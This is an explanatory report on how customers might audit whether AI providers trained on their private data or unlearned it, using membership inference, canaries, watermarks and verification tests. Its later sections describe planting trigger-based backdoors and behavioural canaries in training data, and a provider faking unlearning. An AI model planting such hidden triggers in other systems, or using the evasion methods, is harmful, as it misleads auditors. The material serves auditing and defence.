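*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a test that focuses on the tokens a model predicts wrongly, where training still tends to raise the probability of the correct token. With GPT-2, an old and small model, the test caught 66.3% of Wikipedia passages at a 1% false positive rate after the model had trained on them three times. The detection rate depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. On news articles, it was 82.6% when fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's weights, but 1.5% with LoRA,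 a cheaper technique that trains a small set of added weights. For the larger Llama-2, the rate was 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA.

These tests depend on having the model from before fine-tuning. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested two diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once. The average AUC was 0.90 and 0.94 with the earlier model, but 0.61 and 0.64 without it.

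Reinforcement learning can leave much less for a loss test to find. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so it may never practise predicting the customer's text. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained the same model on the same maths problems in both ways:

| Training | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
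| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.494 |

The reinforcement learning had still changed how the model behaved. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems used in training, and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on similar problems held back. The loss test did not detect this difference because the loss on the reference solutions rose by the same amount for both groups.

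*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that looks for such changes in behaviour directly. It samples several answers to each prompt from the model before and after reinforcement learning, then compares how often the answers are correct and how far the token probabilities have moved. The test achieved AUCs of 0.71 to 0.84 and caught 7–15% of training prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But a full training run went through the prompts 60 times, which probably made them easier to detect. For prompts that the model always answered correctly both before and after training, the test did little better than guessing. It also needs a way to mark answers right or wrong, so it does not directly cover training on users' preferences.

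A tester who has the weights can also train the model further. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) reward a model for reconstructing a suspect text, which should be easier if the text was in its training data. Their method had an AUC of 0.859 on a model they had deliberately trained on competition maths problems.

The stronger results all require access that customers of a closed model usually lack:

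| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Loss threshold or Min-K% | The probability the model gives to every token of the text |
| LiRA | The same, plus many reference models trained on similar data |
| Ilić and colleagues; Jun and No | Token probabilities from the models before and after fine-tuning |
| Liu and colleagues | Token probabilities from the models before and after reinforcement learning, plus a way to check answers |
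| Yin and colleagues | The model's weights |

A provider could run these tests for the customer, but the customer would then have to trust the provider to test the right model and report the result truthfully.

### The false positive rate nobody can measure

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference would not be proof even with better access and better statistics. The customer has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for an innocent provider, which requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the customer's data. But the customer doesn't know the rest of the training set or the exact training procedure, and retraining a large model would cost far too much.

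A common shortcut for estimating the false positive rate is to run the test on other texts that the provider certainly did not use and count the false alarms. This measures how often the test flags unused texts for one fixed model, whereas the false positive rate is how often it would flag one fixed text across models that were not trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a model that happens to behave oddly on one item. Suppose that half of all training runs that exclude draft $x$ produce a model with a loss of 0 on $x$, and the other half produce one with a loss of 1. Every other unseen text has a loss of 1 in every run. The test flags a text as training data when its loss is below 0.5. A customer who tries the test on 1,000 other unseen texts will see no false positives and estimate a rate of zero, but the true false positive rate for the draft is 50%.

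Real models are unlikely to behave this extremely, but the unstable verdicts that Hayes and colleagues found suggest that a milder version of the problem occurs.

Using texts written after the model's training cutoff for comparison adds a second error, because they differ from earlier texts in date and subject, as with WikiMIA. Some researchers reduce this error by comparing papers from the month before the cutoff with papers from the month after. Zhang and colleagues object that this works only for texts close to the cutoff. Providers' stated cutoffs can also be inaccurate, and a provider may have collected some sources much earlier. Neither month's papers would then be in the training set, so comparing them would not reveal training on those sources.

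The argument is strongest for closed models. OLMo 2's data and training recipe are public, and a reference model trained with a different random seed kept 92% of the near-perfect reference's advantage over guessing. A provider, or an auditor with enough access, could in principle train such a reference for a closed model, but a customer would struggle to do so because the data and recipe are secret and training is expensive.

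Someone can also deliberately cause a misleading positive result. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant text online that makes an honestly trained model appear to have used their work. Conversely, a provider may be able to rebut a correct accusation with a forged training log, according to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023).

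Long verbatim copying is much better evidence. If a short prompt makes a model produce 50 tokens of a distinctive unpublished text, coincidence is hardly plausible. As a rough bound, if the tester tries a set of prompts $P$, and $U$ is the set of plausible continuations, all about equally likely, then

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|P|}{|U|}.$$

With 100 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, the bound is one in ten million. The tester should use an account with no history, because a chatbot that can look up old conversations could repeat their text without having trained on it.

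But models rarely reproduce text they saw once. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 training items that LiRA had correctly flagged. Even the easiest item would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Failing to extract a text is therefore very weak evidence that the provider did not train on it.

### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference, the main rival approach, tests whether a provider trained on a collection of texts. Weak signals from individual texts can add up, much as a coin's slight bias becomes obvious after enough tosses.

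In Maini and colleagues' version, an author has a suspect set, such as published chapters, and a private set of comparable texts that the provider could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The tester computes 52 membership scores for every text, then uses half of each set to fit a linear formula that weights the scores by how well they separate the two sets. The tester applies the formula to the other half and uses a t-test to check whether the difference between the two sets' averages is larger than chance would explain.

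The method correctly identified the training data in all 20 parts of Pythia's dataset, with p-values below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when the team compared two sets of unseen text. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, since it allows up to one false alarm in ten even when every assumption holds. However, many of the p-values were far smaller.

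Banaei and colleagues also found collections much easier to test. With their near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting use at a 5% false positive rate. With only the public checkpoint from before that stage of training, the test needed 87 pairs.

Both results depend on a fair comparison set. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts. The model had been trained on neither, but the test gave a false positive in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not have helped, because the difference between the two kinds of text would remain.

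Unpublished drafts have this problem too, since final versions are usually more polished. Zhang and colleagues object more fundamentally that publishing a text changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia and news articles, but not the books, would still assign a much higher probability to the published version than to a copy with the other name. The test would then wrongly indicate that the provider had trained on the books.

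### Does the objection apply to private prompts?

The objection depends on other people reading the text and writing about it. Nobody writes reviews or fan pages about a prompt that only the customer and the provider have seen, so this part of the argument mostly does not apply to material that stays private until the provider trains the model.

It returns if the customer later publishes a paper based on the prompts, gives a talk about them, or sends them to another service that leaks them. Mathematicians such as Buckmaster and Thom work on problems with a large public literature, and a model could learn similar ideas from that literature. A comparison set on the same problems would help cancel out this effect.

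Private prompts can also reach a model indirectly if the provider removes a conversation from the training set but keeps data derived from it. A positive test would then be a false positive under Zhang and colleagues' null hypothesis, because the original text was not in the training data, but it would be a correct warning for a customer worried about derived data.

However, the test would probably be less sensitive to such data. Banaei and colleagues trained on the source code of scientific papers and then measured the effect on text extracted from the PDFs, where only about a third of the effect remained. A paraphrase changes the wording much more than PDF extraction does.

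Comparable texts are harder to find for private prompts because people do not choose at random what to paste into a chatbot. They may send difficult passages and hold back routine ones, or send rough notes and hold back the finished text. The chatbot may also have written part of a draft, and text in a model's own style can be easy for it to predict without any further training. To avoid these differences, the customer can toss a coin to decide whether to send each item. Tests on random canaries take this idea further.

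The comparison set must also stay secret from the provider, but the customer has to submit it to the provider's model to compute the scores. If the provider stores those requests, the customer can't assume that the next model wasn't trained on the texts. Maini and colleagues propose that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, run the test with access to the model's losses.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a method that needs only the model's answers, not token probabilities. But the method does not cover cases where the provider trained on fewer than half of the suspect texts, which is a serious limit if a provider trains on a small sample of its users' conversations.

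### From a test result to a probability

Suppose that a customer tests one document and gets the accuracy of Banaei and colleagues' basic comparison, with a true positive rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%. Before the test, the customer puts the probability that the provider used the document at 5%. Bayes' rule turns this prior, $\pi$, and a positive result into a new probability:

$$P(\text{used} \mid +) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

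If 10,000 customers were in the same position and the provider had used the documents of 500 of them, the test would flag 19 of those 500 and 95 of the other 9,500. Only 19 of the 114 flags would be correct, so a positive result raises the probability that the provider used a customer's documents to 17%, from 5% before the test.

The customer learns very little from a negative result, because the test usually comes back negative whether or not a document was used. It comes back negative for 481 of the 500 used documents and 9,405 of the 9,500 unused ones. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a document was used only from 5% to 4.9% (481 out of 9,886).

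The prior depends on the customer's situation. It should be higher for a personal account with training switched on than for a business account whose terms rule out training. The table compares the weak test with one as accurate as Ilić and colleagues' test on GPT-2, which had a true positive rate of 66.3% at the same false positive rate:

| Probability before the test | Weak test, positive | Weak test, negative | Strong test, positive | Strong test, negative |
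|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.19% | 12% | 0.07% |
| 5% | 17% | 4.9% | 78% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 79% | 49% | 98.5% | 25% |

All these figures assume a false positive rate of 1%, which the customer of a closed model cannot confirm. If the true rate were 5%, the weak test would flag 475 innocent cases along with the 19 real ones. The probability after a positive result would then be 3.8%, lower than before the test. For the strong test, that probability would fall from 78% to 41%.

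A negative result is more useful when it comes from a good test on a whole collection. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting use and a 5% false positive rate, as in the 13-pair experiment, a negative result lowers the probability that the data was used from, say, 50% to 17%. But that experiment had a near-identical model for comparison, which a customer of a closed service does not have. The negative result would also apply only to the model tested.

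## Does planting marked data in advance give stronger proof?

Planting marked data in advance gives much stronger proof when the result is positive. With an ordinary membership inference test, the customer can't tell how often the test would flag a provider that never trained on the data. A customer who plants randomly chosen data can calculate an upper limit on that rate, because it depends on the customer's random draw and not on the model. A negative result is still weak evidence that the provider didn't train on the data, unless the customer also knows how likely the test was to find the marks.

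### Ranking a random number

Zhang and colleagues recommend a rank test. The customer draws a string $x$ at random from a set of $N$ possibilities, puts it in a document, and sends the document to the provider. When a new model comes out, a tester measures its loss on all $N$ strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. If $x$ is among the first $k$, the customer concludes that the provider trained on it.

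Suppose the provider did not use the document, so the draw had no effect on the model. The model's losses still put the $N$ strings in some order, but only $k$ of them can fill the first $k$ places. The chance that the customer happened to draw one of those is at most $k/N$, so

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr\big[\text{rank}(x) \le k \mid x \text{ not used}\big] \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

This holds for any model, including one that behaves oddly on a few strings, so nobody has to retrain the model or see its training data.

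For example, a business could add a random nine-digit reference number to a document. There are a billion such numbers, so if the planted one ranks in the top 1,000, the false positive rate is at most one in a million.

The bound holds only if the customer chooses the marker uniformly at random, because many models would give 123-456-789 a low loss even without training on the customer's data. The choice must also be independent of the model if the provider did not use the data. Independence fails if a colleague posts the document on a public forum, or if the chatbot can look up old conversations during the test. It can also fail for a public marker, because a model could learn the marker from any web page that quotes it. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), every task in BIG-bench, a collection of AI tests, contains the same kind of identifying string.

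Scoring a billion strings would take a lot of computation, but the tester can compare $x$ with just $M$ randomly drawn alternatives. If $x$ ranks $r$-th among the $M+1$ strings, the bound is $r/(M+1)$. With 9,999 alternatives, the smallest possible bound is one in 10,000.

### How many copies a model needs

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed this kind of ranking to help companies check their own models for leaks. They measure memorisation by a canary's exposure:

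$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 \text{rank}(x).$$

Each extra point of exposure halves the canary's relative rank, so an exposure of 10 puts it in the top 0.1%. The maximum exposure for a nine-digit number is about 30. One number reached this maximum after the team inserted it into 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text.

Canaries are harder to detect in large training sets. The team also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting canaries among about a billion sequences of words. A canary that appeared only once left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies raised its exposure only to 10.

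In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up passages into books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. They could not detect passages repeated 100 times in a book. Passages of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748. Those copies add up to 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment, so few authors would want to add them.

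In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add the same random string to many documents and compare the model's loss on it with its loss on random alternatives. For a realistic test, they used BLOOM-176B, an open model whose training data included random-looking hashes from StackExchange. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times, at a 5% false positive rate. Some long hashes needed only 12 occurrences, because averaging over more characters reduces the noise. Repeating a hash many times within one document helped less than spreading it over several.

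### Sending one of two wordings

A customer can avoid repetition by marking many documents differently. For each document, they prepare two equivalent wordings, toss a coin to choose which one to send, and keep the other secret. If the provider did not use the documents, the coin tosses had no effect on the model. Excluding ties, the number of pairs in which the sent wording has the lower loss then follows a binomial distribution with probability one half.

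Suppose training raises this probability only to 55%. With 1,000 pairs, the customer would expect the sent wording to have the lower loss in about 550. An innocent provider would have less than a 0.1% chance of producing at least that many.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) tested a more elaborate version. A language model writes several paraphrases of each text. Each paraphrase carries a watermark, which is a slight statistical preference for certain words determined by a secret key. The owner releases one paraphrase and compares the suspect model's loss on it with the average for the others. The team trained a model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four sets of test questions, with each question appearing once. Each set contained fewer than 67,000 tokens, or 0.001% of the data. The p-values ranged from $7 \times 10^{-4}$ to $7 \times 10^{-6}$, while ordinary membership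 inference did no better than guessing.

Both wordings have to come from the same process. Language models often assign higher probability to machine-written text, so comparing a person's original with a machine paraphrase could produce a false result. On data the models had not seen, STAMP's p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, which gives no sign of systematic bias.

Another test checks the model's predictions for the watermark itself. The key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the customer rewrites text to contain more green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will predict green words more often than chance. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea for images, marking between 1% and 20% of the training set. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found similar traces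 in language models fine-tuned on watermarked text. Zhang and colleagues put the share of marked text needed for confident detection as low as 5%, but one customer is unlikely to supply that much of a large provider's training data.

The choice of green words must also be independent of the words a model would predict without training on the marked text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested WaterMax, a scheme that selects text already containing many green words. A model that never trained on that text still tends to predict the same words, and the test gave such a model a p-value of one in a million. The calculation was exact, but it assumed independence, which WaterMax's selection removes.

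### Marks that can survive reinforcement learning

Random strings work poorly if a provider uses customer conversations only for reinforcement learning. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that models memorised less than 1% of the prompts used in that stage.

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, therefore try to teach the model a behavior instead of planting a string. They put a random marker in a document and tell the model to include an odd signature in its answer if the marker is present. They then give higher ratings to answers that contain the signature. If the provider trains on the documents and ratings together, the model should become slightly more likely to write the signature when a new document contains the marker.

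For each of two datasets, the team trained 100 small models, half with the documents and half without. When 1% of the training examples were marked, the test detected 67% of the violations on a question-answering dataset and 60% on meeting summaries, at a 10% false positive rate. When 0.1% were marked, the signal almost disappeared. A conventional canary of random tokens did no better than guessing.

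Published reinforcement learning datasets contain roughly 31,000 to 144,000 examples, so 1% would be about 300 to 1,400 conversations. A determined business could send that many, but commercial datasets may be much larger. The test also set its threshold using 50 models known not to have trained on the marked data, and a customer doesn't have such models. If the customer instead drew the marker at random and ranked it against unused markers, the $k/N$ bound would hold again.

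| Method | Marked data in the experiment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 copies among about a billion sequences | Token probabilities | Canary in the top 0.1% |
| Copyright traps, Meeus and colleagues | 1,000 copies of a 100-token passage | Token probabilities | AUC of 0.748 |
| Data watermarks, Wei and colleagues | About 90 copies | Token probabilities | Reliable detection at a 5% false positive rate |
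| Paraphrases, Rastogi and colleagues | Many texts, each seen once | Token probabilities | p-values below 0.001 |
| Radioactive text, Sander and colleagues | 5% of the training text, according to Zhang and colleagues | The model's predicted words | High confidence |
| Behavioural canaries, Chen and colleagues | 1% of the reinforcement learning data | Token probabilities | 60–67% detection at a 10% false positive rate |

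### Getting the text back out

Extracting text verbatim from a model can also prove that the model was trained on it, but this works mostly for text that appears many times in the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long, nearly word-for-word passages of the first Harry Potter book from four commercial models. The longest passage from each model ranged from 821 words (GPT-4.1) to 9,070 words (Gemini 2.5 Pro). That book is widely copied, whereas a private draft might appear in the training data only once.

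Extraction also doesn't show exactly what the provider trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models could complete some passages word for word even after the researchers had filtered exact matches out of the training data, because near copies can be enough. A customer who extracts a private text therefore has strong evidence that its content reached the model, but not that the provider used that particular file.

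With a planted number, the tester can calculate the exact chance of a false positive. Ten guesses at a nine-digit number give a false positive rate of at most one in 100 million, and the tester needs no token probabilities. But the model must have memorised the number very well for this to work. Carlini and colleagues could extract only canaries with an exposure above 31, whereas a rank test needs an exposure of only 10 for a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

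### A protocol for a business

A business could combine these methods to test a promise about private prompts:

1. **Prepare the marks.** Create separate random marks for each provider, account type and privacy setting. Include a personal account with training switched on, as a positive control, and a set of marks that nobody ever sends.
2. **Commit to them.** Choose a long secret $s$ and publish a timestamped hash of $s$ and the test plan. Then wait for a public random value $b$, such as the result of a scheduled lottery, and use $H(s \| b)$ to select the marks. The business can't pick favourable marks, and nobody can work them out without $s$.
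3. **Plant them.** Spread the marks over many ordinary conversations, and keep the records of each request. A trusted outsider should ideally do this, because the hash doesn't prove that the business sent the marks only to the provider.
4. **Test each new model.** Use an account with no history, and submit the planted and unplanted versions equally often and in random order. Keep a fresh batch of marks for each model, since the provider may store the test questions.
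5. **Correct for repeated testing.** Divide the acceptable false positive rate by the number of planned tests.

With 25 models and four sets of marks, the business would run 100 tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, each test needs a false positive rate of no more than one in 10,000, so a nine-digit number would have to rank in the top 100,000. If a test is positive, the business should still test the same model again with an unused batch. The chance that an innocent provider fails both tests is at most one in 100 million.

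It is easier to show that a provider used some of the documents than to show which ones. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) tested collections of scientific papers in which half the papers had been in the training data. With 100 papers, a test of the whole collection detected every time that some had been used. A procedure for identifying individual papers, with false discoveries limited to 10%, found fewer than a tenth of those used.

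### What can remove the marks

Training teams routinely delete duplicates, which can remove a string repeated 90 times. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying each copy slightly, since models can also memorise near-duplicates. Sending one of two wordings avoids the problem because it doesn't require repeating a mark.

Filters may also remove the marks. For example, software that strips out personal information may delete a nine-digit number because it looks like a US social security number. *LexiMark* (2025) substitutes words instead, which is harder to spot than a random string. For software companies, *RepoMark* (2025) aims to mark as few as 10 to 50 code files without changing what the programs do. Invisible characters can survive copying and routine cleaning, but Raz, Putrevu and colleagues found in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware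 Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) that withstanding deliberate attacks requires marks in the wording itself. They tested whether the marks stayed in the text, not whether a model learned them.

Paraphrasing removes most marks based on wording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 after complete paraphrasing, but only in simulations, not in tests on real language models. Invented facts are more promising. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants passages about a made-up entity, and a tester later asks the model about it. These facts remained detectable after further training and fine-tuning. If the customer draws five attributes at random from 20 options each, a model that wasn't trained on the data has a one in 3.2 million chance of guessing them all.

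Derived data is harder to trace. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) shows that the surprising canaries that work best on a model trained directly on them have little influence on synthetic text made from the data. Canaries that fit the subject and contain a short surprising part work better. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) looks for fainter traces by training a second model on the synthetic text, but a customer would need the provider to hand over that text. If the provider keeps only a technique and rewrites everything around it, there may be no planted marks left.

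Most of the tests also need token probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have offered them through their APIs, but *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interfaces to leading models now reveal little or no such information. Its alternative test checks only whether the model predicts the next word correctly, with and without related text placed before it. The extra text usually helps the model predict an unfamiliar document but can disrupt its recall of a memorised one. An audit of 100 documents takes about 3,200 requests.

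On open models, this method separated training collections from others with an AUC of 0.952. However, the unseen collections were newer, so differences in date may have helped. Randomly planted wordings would remove that problem. The tester must also be able to make the model continue a given text, which some providers no longer allow.

### When would a negative result count?

As with ordinary membership inference, the value of a negative result depends on $q$, the probability that the test would detect the kind of use the customer is worried about. If the false positive rate is tiny, a negative result lowers the probability of that use from 50% to $(1-q)/(2-q)$, which is about 5% for $q = 95\%$ but 47% for $q = 10\%$.

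To estimate $q$, the customer would need to know how many marks reach training. Suppose they send 1,000 marked conversations, the provider samples 1% of conversations for training, and filters remove half of the marks. About five copies would reach training. The customer would have to send 18,000 conversations to reach the 90 copies needed for BLOOM.

Even 90 copies might not be enough for a newer model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 or 500 billion tokens and randomly inserted texts up to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set, and it could fade if the text did not appear again later. If only relative frequency mattered, 90 copies in BLOOM's 341-billion-token training set would be equivalent to about 4,000 in a 15-trillion-token set like Llama 3's. The number needed could be lower because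 larger models memorise more, and much lower for a small fine-tuning set.

The customer can measure part of this with the positive control. If the test finds marks from the personal account, which has training switched on, but none from the business account, that is some evidence that the provider did not train on the business data. If it finds no marks from either account, the test was probably too weak. The comparison assumes that the provider would process both accounts' data in the same way.

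An auditor with inside access could do better by inserting known marks into the provider's training process and counting how many the test detects. *CleanScore* (2026) did something similar for audits of AI benchmarks, by adding artificial effects to its measurements. With 100 questions, its main test never detected an unfair advantage of ten percentage points or less, and detected a 20-point advantage only 4% of the time, so a clean result from an audit that small would be very weak evidence that there was no unfair advantage.

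A dishonest provider that recognises the marks can still defeat the test by deleting them, or by training on everyone's data except that of suspected testers.

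## Can a customer verify that a trained model has unlearned their data?

To remove a customer's data from a trained model, the provider needs machine unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the data. A customer can sometimes detect that a provider skipped unlearning, but no test of the finished model can confirm that the provider did it.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

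In exact unlearning, the provider deletes the data and retrains the model from scratch. Approximate unlearning takes less computation because the provider adjusts the existing weights to get close to what retraining would have produced. For example, the provider can record how much each batch of data changed the weights and later subtract those changes, or set the weights that matter most for the unwanted data to zero.

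Training involves random choices, so two honest retraining runs produce different weights. The formal definition of unlearning therefore compares probability distributions. Let $D$ be the training set, $U$ the customer's data in it, $\Theta_u$ the model after unlearning, and $\Theta_r$ a model retrained on $D \setminus U$. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines unlearning as exact if $\Theta_u$ and $\Theta_r$ have the same distribution.

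Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be close. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms for Machine Unlearning* describes a strict version, certified unlearning, which borrows its guarantee from differential privacy. In the usual form of that guarantee, every set $S$ of possible models must satisfy

$$\Pr[\Theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_r \in S] + \delta,$$

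and the same must hold with $\Theta_u$ and $\Theta_r$ swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, for example, unlearning can make no outcome more than about 10.5% likelier than retraining would.

A customer can't check either condition because they see one model rather than a distribution and have no retrained model to compare it with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* says that definitions of this kind are generally not auditable.

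### Retraining one shard at a time

Retraining a large model after every deletion request would cost too much. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training makes exact unlearning less expensive. The provider splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*). An item can influence only the model for its own shard, so the provider has to retrain only that model to remove the item. With 20 equal shards, this means retraining on about 5% of the data.

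The provider can also divide each shard into slices, train on them in order, and save a checkpoint after each one. If the deleted item was in the eighth slice of ten, training can restart from the checkpoint after the seventh.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. With $s$ shards and $n$ deletions of randomly placed items, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$s\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)^n\right].$$

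For 20 shards and 50 deletions, that is about 18.5, so the provider would have to retrain almost everything.

SISA is probably a poor fit for large language models, because each model would learn from only a fraction of the text. A provider could get some of the same benefit by using customer conversations only in a late fine-tuning stage and repeating just that stage after a deletion. Either arrangement makes it less expensive to remove a customer's data, but the customer still has to trust the provider's account of which data went into each model or training stage.

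### Testing before and after deletion

An obvious check is to run a membership test before and after the deletion request. If the model's loss on a draft was unusually low before, unlearning should raise it to a normal level.

But the test must be able to detect the draft before unlearning. With a test as weak as the basic comparison on OLMo 2, about 96% of customers whose documents were used would have no initial signal, so they could not check whether unlearning had removed it.

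The provider may also have changed the model in other ways between the two tests. The customer can partly correct for this by also testing similar texts that the provider never received. If the loss on the draft rises by 0.15 and the loss on the other texts rises by 0.05, only the remaining 0.10 could be due to unlearning.

A randomly chosen mark gives a much clearer test. If a planted number still gets a very high rank after the provider claims to have retrained, that is strong evidence that the number or a copy of it stayed in the training data, or that the provider never retrained. A low rank is harder to interpret, because later training can weaken a mark even if the provider hasn't unlearned anything.

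### Backdoors that should disappear

In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) had users plant a stronger signal called a backdoor, a secret pattern that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer. In one experiment, the model sorted news articles into four topics. Each participating user picked four random words, inserted them near the end of some of their articles, and labelled those articles with a topic of their choice. The model learned to assign that topic to articles containing the four words.

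After asking for deletion, the user submits new articles containing the words. A model trained on the user's data gave the chosen topic 95.6% of the time, while a model not trained on it did so 26.5% of the time, which is close to random guessing.

The user can turn this difference into a test with known error rates. Suppose they send 30 articles and accept a false positive rate of at most one in 1,000. They should then accuse the provider if at least 17 answers show the chosen topic. If $p$ is the backdoor's success rate when the provider kept the data, the chance that the provider escapes is

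$$\beta = \sum_{k=0}^{16} \binom{30}{k} p^k (1-p)^{30-k},$$

or about $7 \times 10^{-12}$ for $p = 0.956$. The test also worked on images, even when the provider used a defence designed to remove backdoors:

| Training data | Backdoor success, data kept | Backdoor success, data removed | Chance of missing a violation | The same, if the provider uses the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 95.6% | 11.0% | $3 \times 10^{-22}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
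| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95.7% | 7.8% | $4 \times 10^{-24}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 93.9% | 0.1% | $2 \times 10^{-34}$ | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| News articles (AG News) | 95.6% | 26.5% | $7 \times 10^{-12}$ | Defence not applicable |

These error rates depend on favourable conditions. In the experiments behind the table, 5% of users took part and marked half their data. The news dataset had only 580 users, so one participant's marked articles made up nearly 0.1% of it on average. Few customers could supply such a large share of a commercial model's training data.

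The users also chose the labels, whereas a chatbot customer can at most rate the answers. Sommer and colleagues assume that the provider cannot tell who is asking, since it could otherwise show each user a model trained without that user's data. They recommend testing soon after the request, before further training gradually removes the backdoor. The test covers only one model and does not show whether the data remains in other models or stored files.

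*TruVRF* (2024) warns that backdoors raise security concerns and that a provider may be able to remove them. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest provider can pass both backdoor tests and checks that repeat the training steps while keeping what the model learned from the supposedly deleted data. A customer therefore has strong evidence against the provider if a backdoor still works after the claimed deletion, but only weak evidence of unlearning if it has stopped working.

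### Information that can return

A language model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information. For example, a provider might train a model to refuse questions about a customer's project. The customer would then get the same refusal whether the details were gone from the weights or only harder to extract.

Someone with access to the weights can test whether a model has unlearned data by briefly training it on the data again and measuring how quickly the information returns. Zhang and colleagues list this "relearning time" among the common measures of unlearning, but point out that the customer would need a model retrained without the data for comparison. The comparison is necessary because a capable model may quickly learn a fact it has never seen.

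Invented facts can avoid that problem. Suppose a customer's documents contained ten invented facts, chosen at random. A tester could retrain the model on five of them and ask about the other five. A model that had never seen the documents would be very unlikely to guess all five, so correct answers would be strong evidence that the information had stayed in the weights.

Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.51 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5. When most of the changes are this small, compressing the unlearned model gives almost the same result as compressing the original. Customers can run both tests on open-weight models, but not on closed models that they can reach only through an API.

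### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues argue that even full access to the weights could not settle whether a provider had unlearned an item. Each training step changes the weights by an average over a batch of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(w_t, x_i).$$

Here $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, $\eta$ sets the step size, and each gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows how one example would change the weights. In a toy model with a single weight, a batch with gradients 3 and 5 produces exactly the same update as a batch with gradients 2 and 6, because both average 4. This is true even if only the first batch contains the customer's document.

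Real gradients have one component for each weight, so an exact match is much harder to find. But averages over large batches tend to be similar. If $\mu$ is the average gradient over the whole source of data, $\sigma^2$ the total variance of single-example gradients, and $\bar g$ the average for one batch, then

$$\Pr\big[\|\bar g - \mu\| \ge \gamma\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\gamma^2}.$$

Suppose $\sigma^2/\gamma^2 = 100$. Two independent batches of 1,000 examples then have at least an 81% chance of both falling within $\gamma$ of $\mu$. For batches of 10,000, the chance is at least 98%.

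The team tested the idea on a small model that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they looked for replacement batches without it. With batches of 1,000 images, they found replacements that reproduced the updated weights with an error of about $10^{-6}$.

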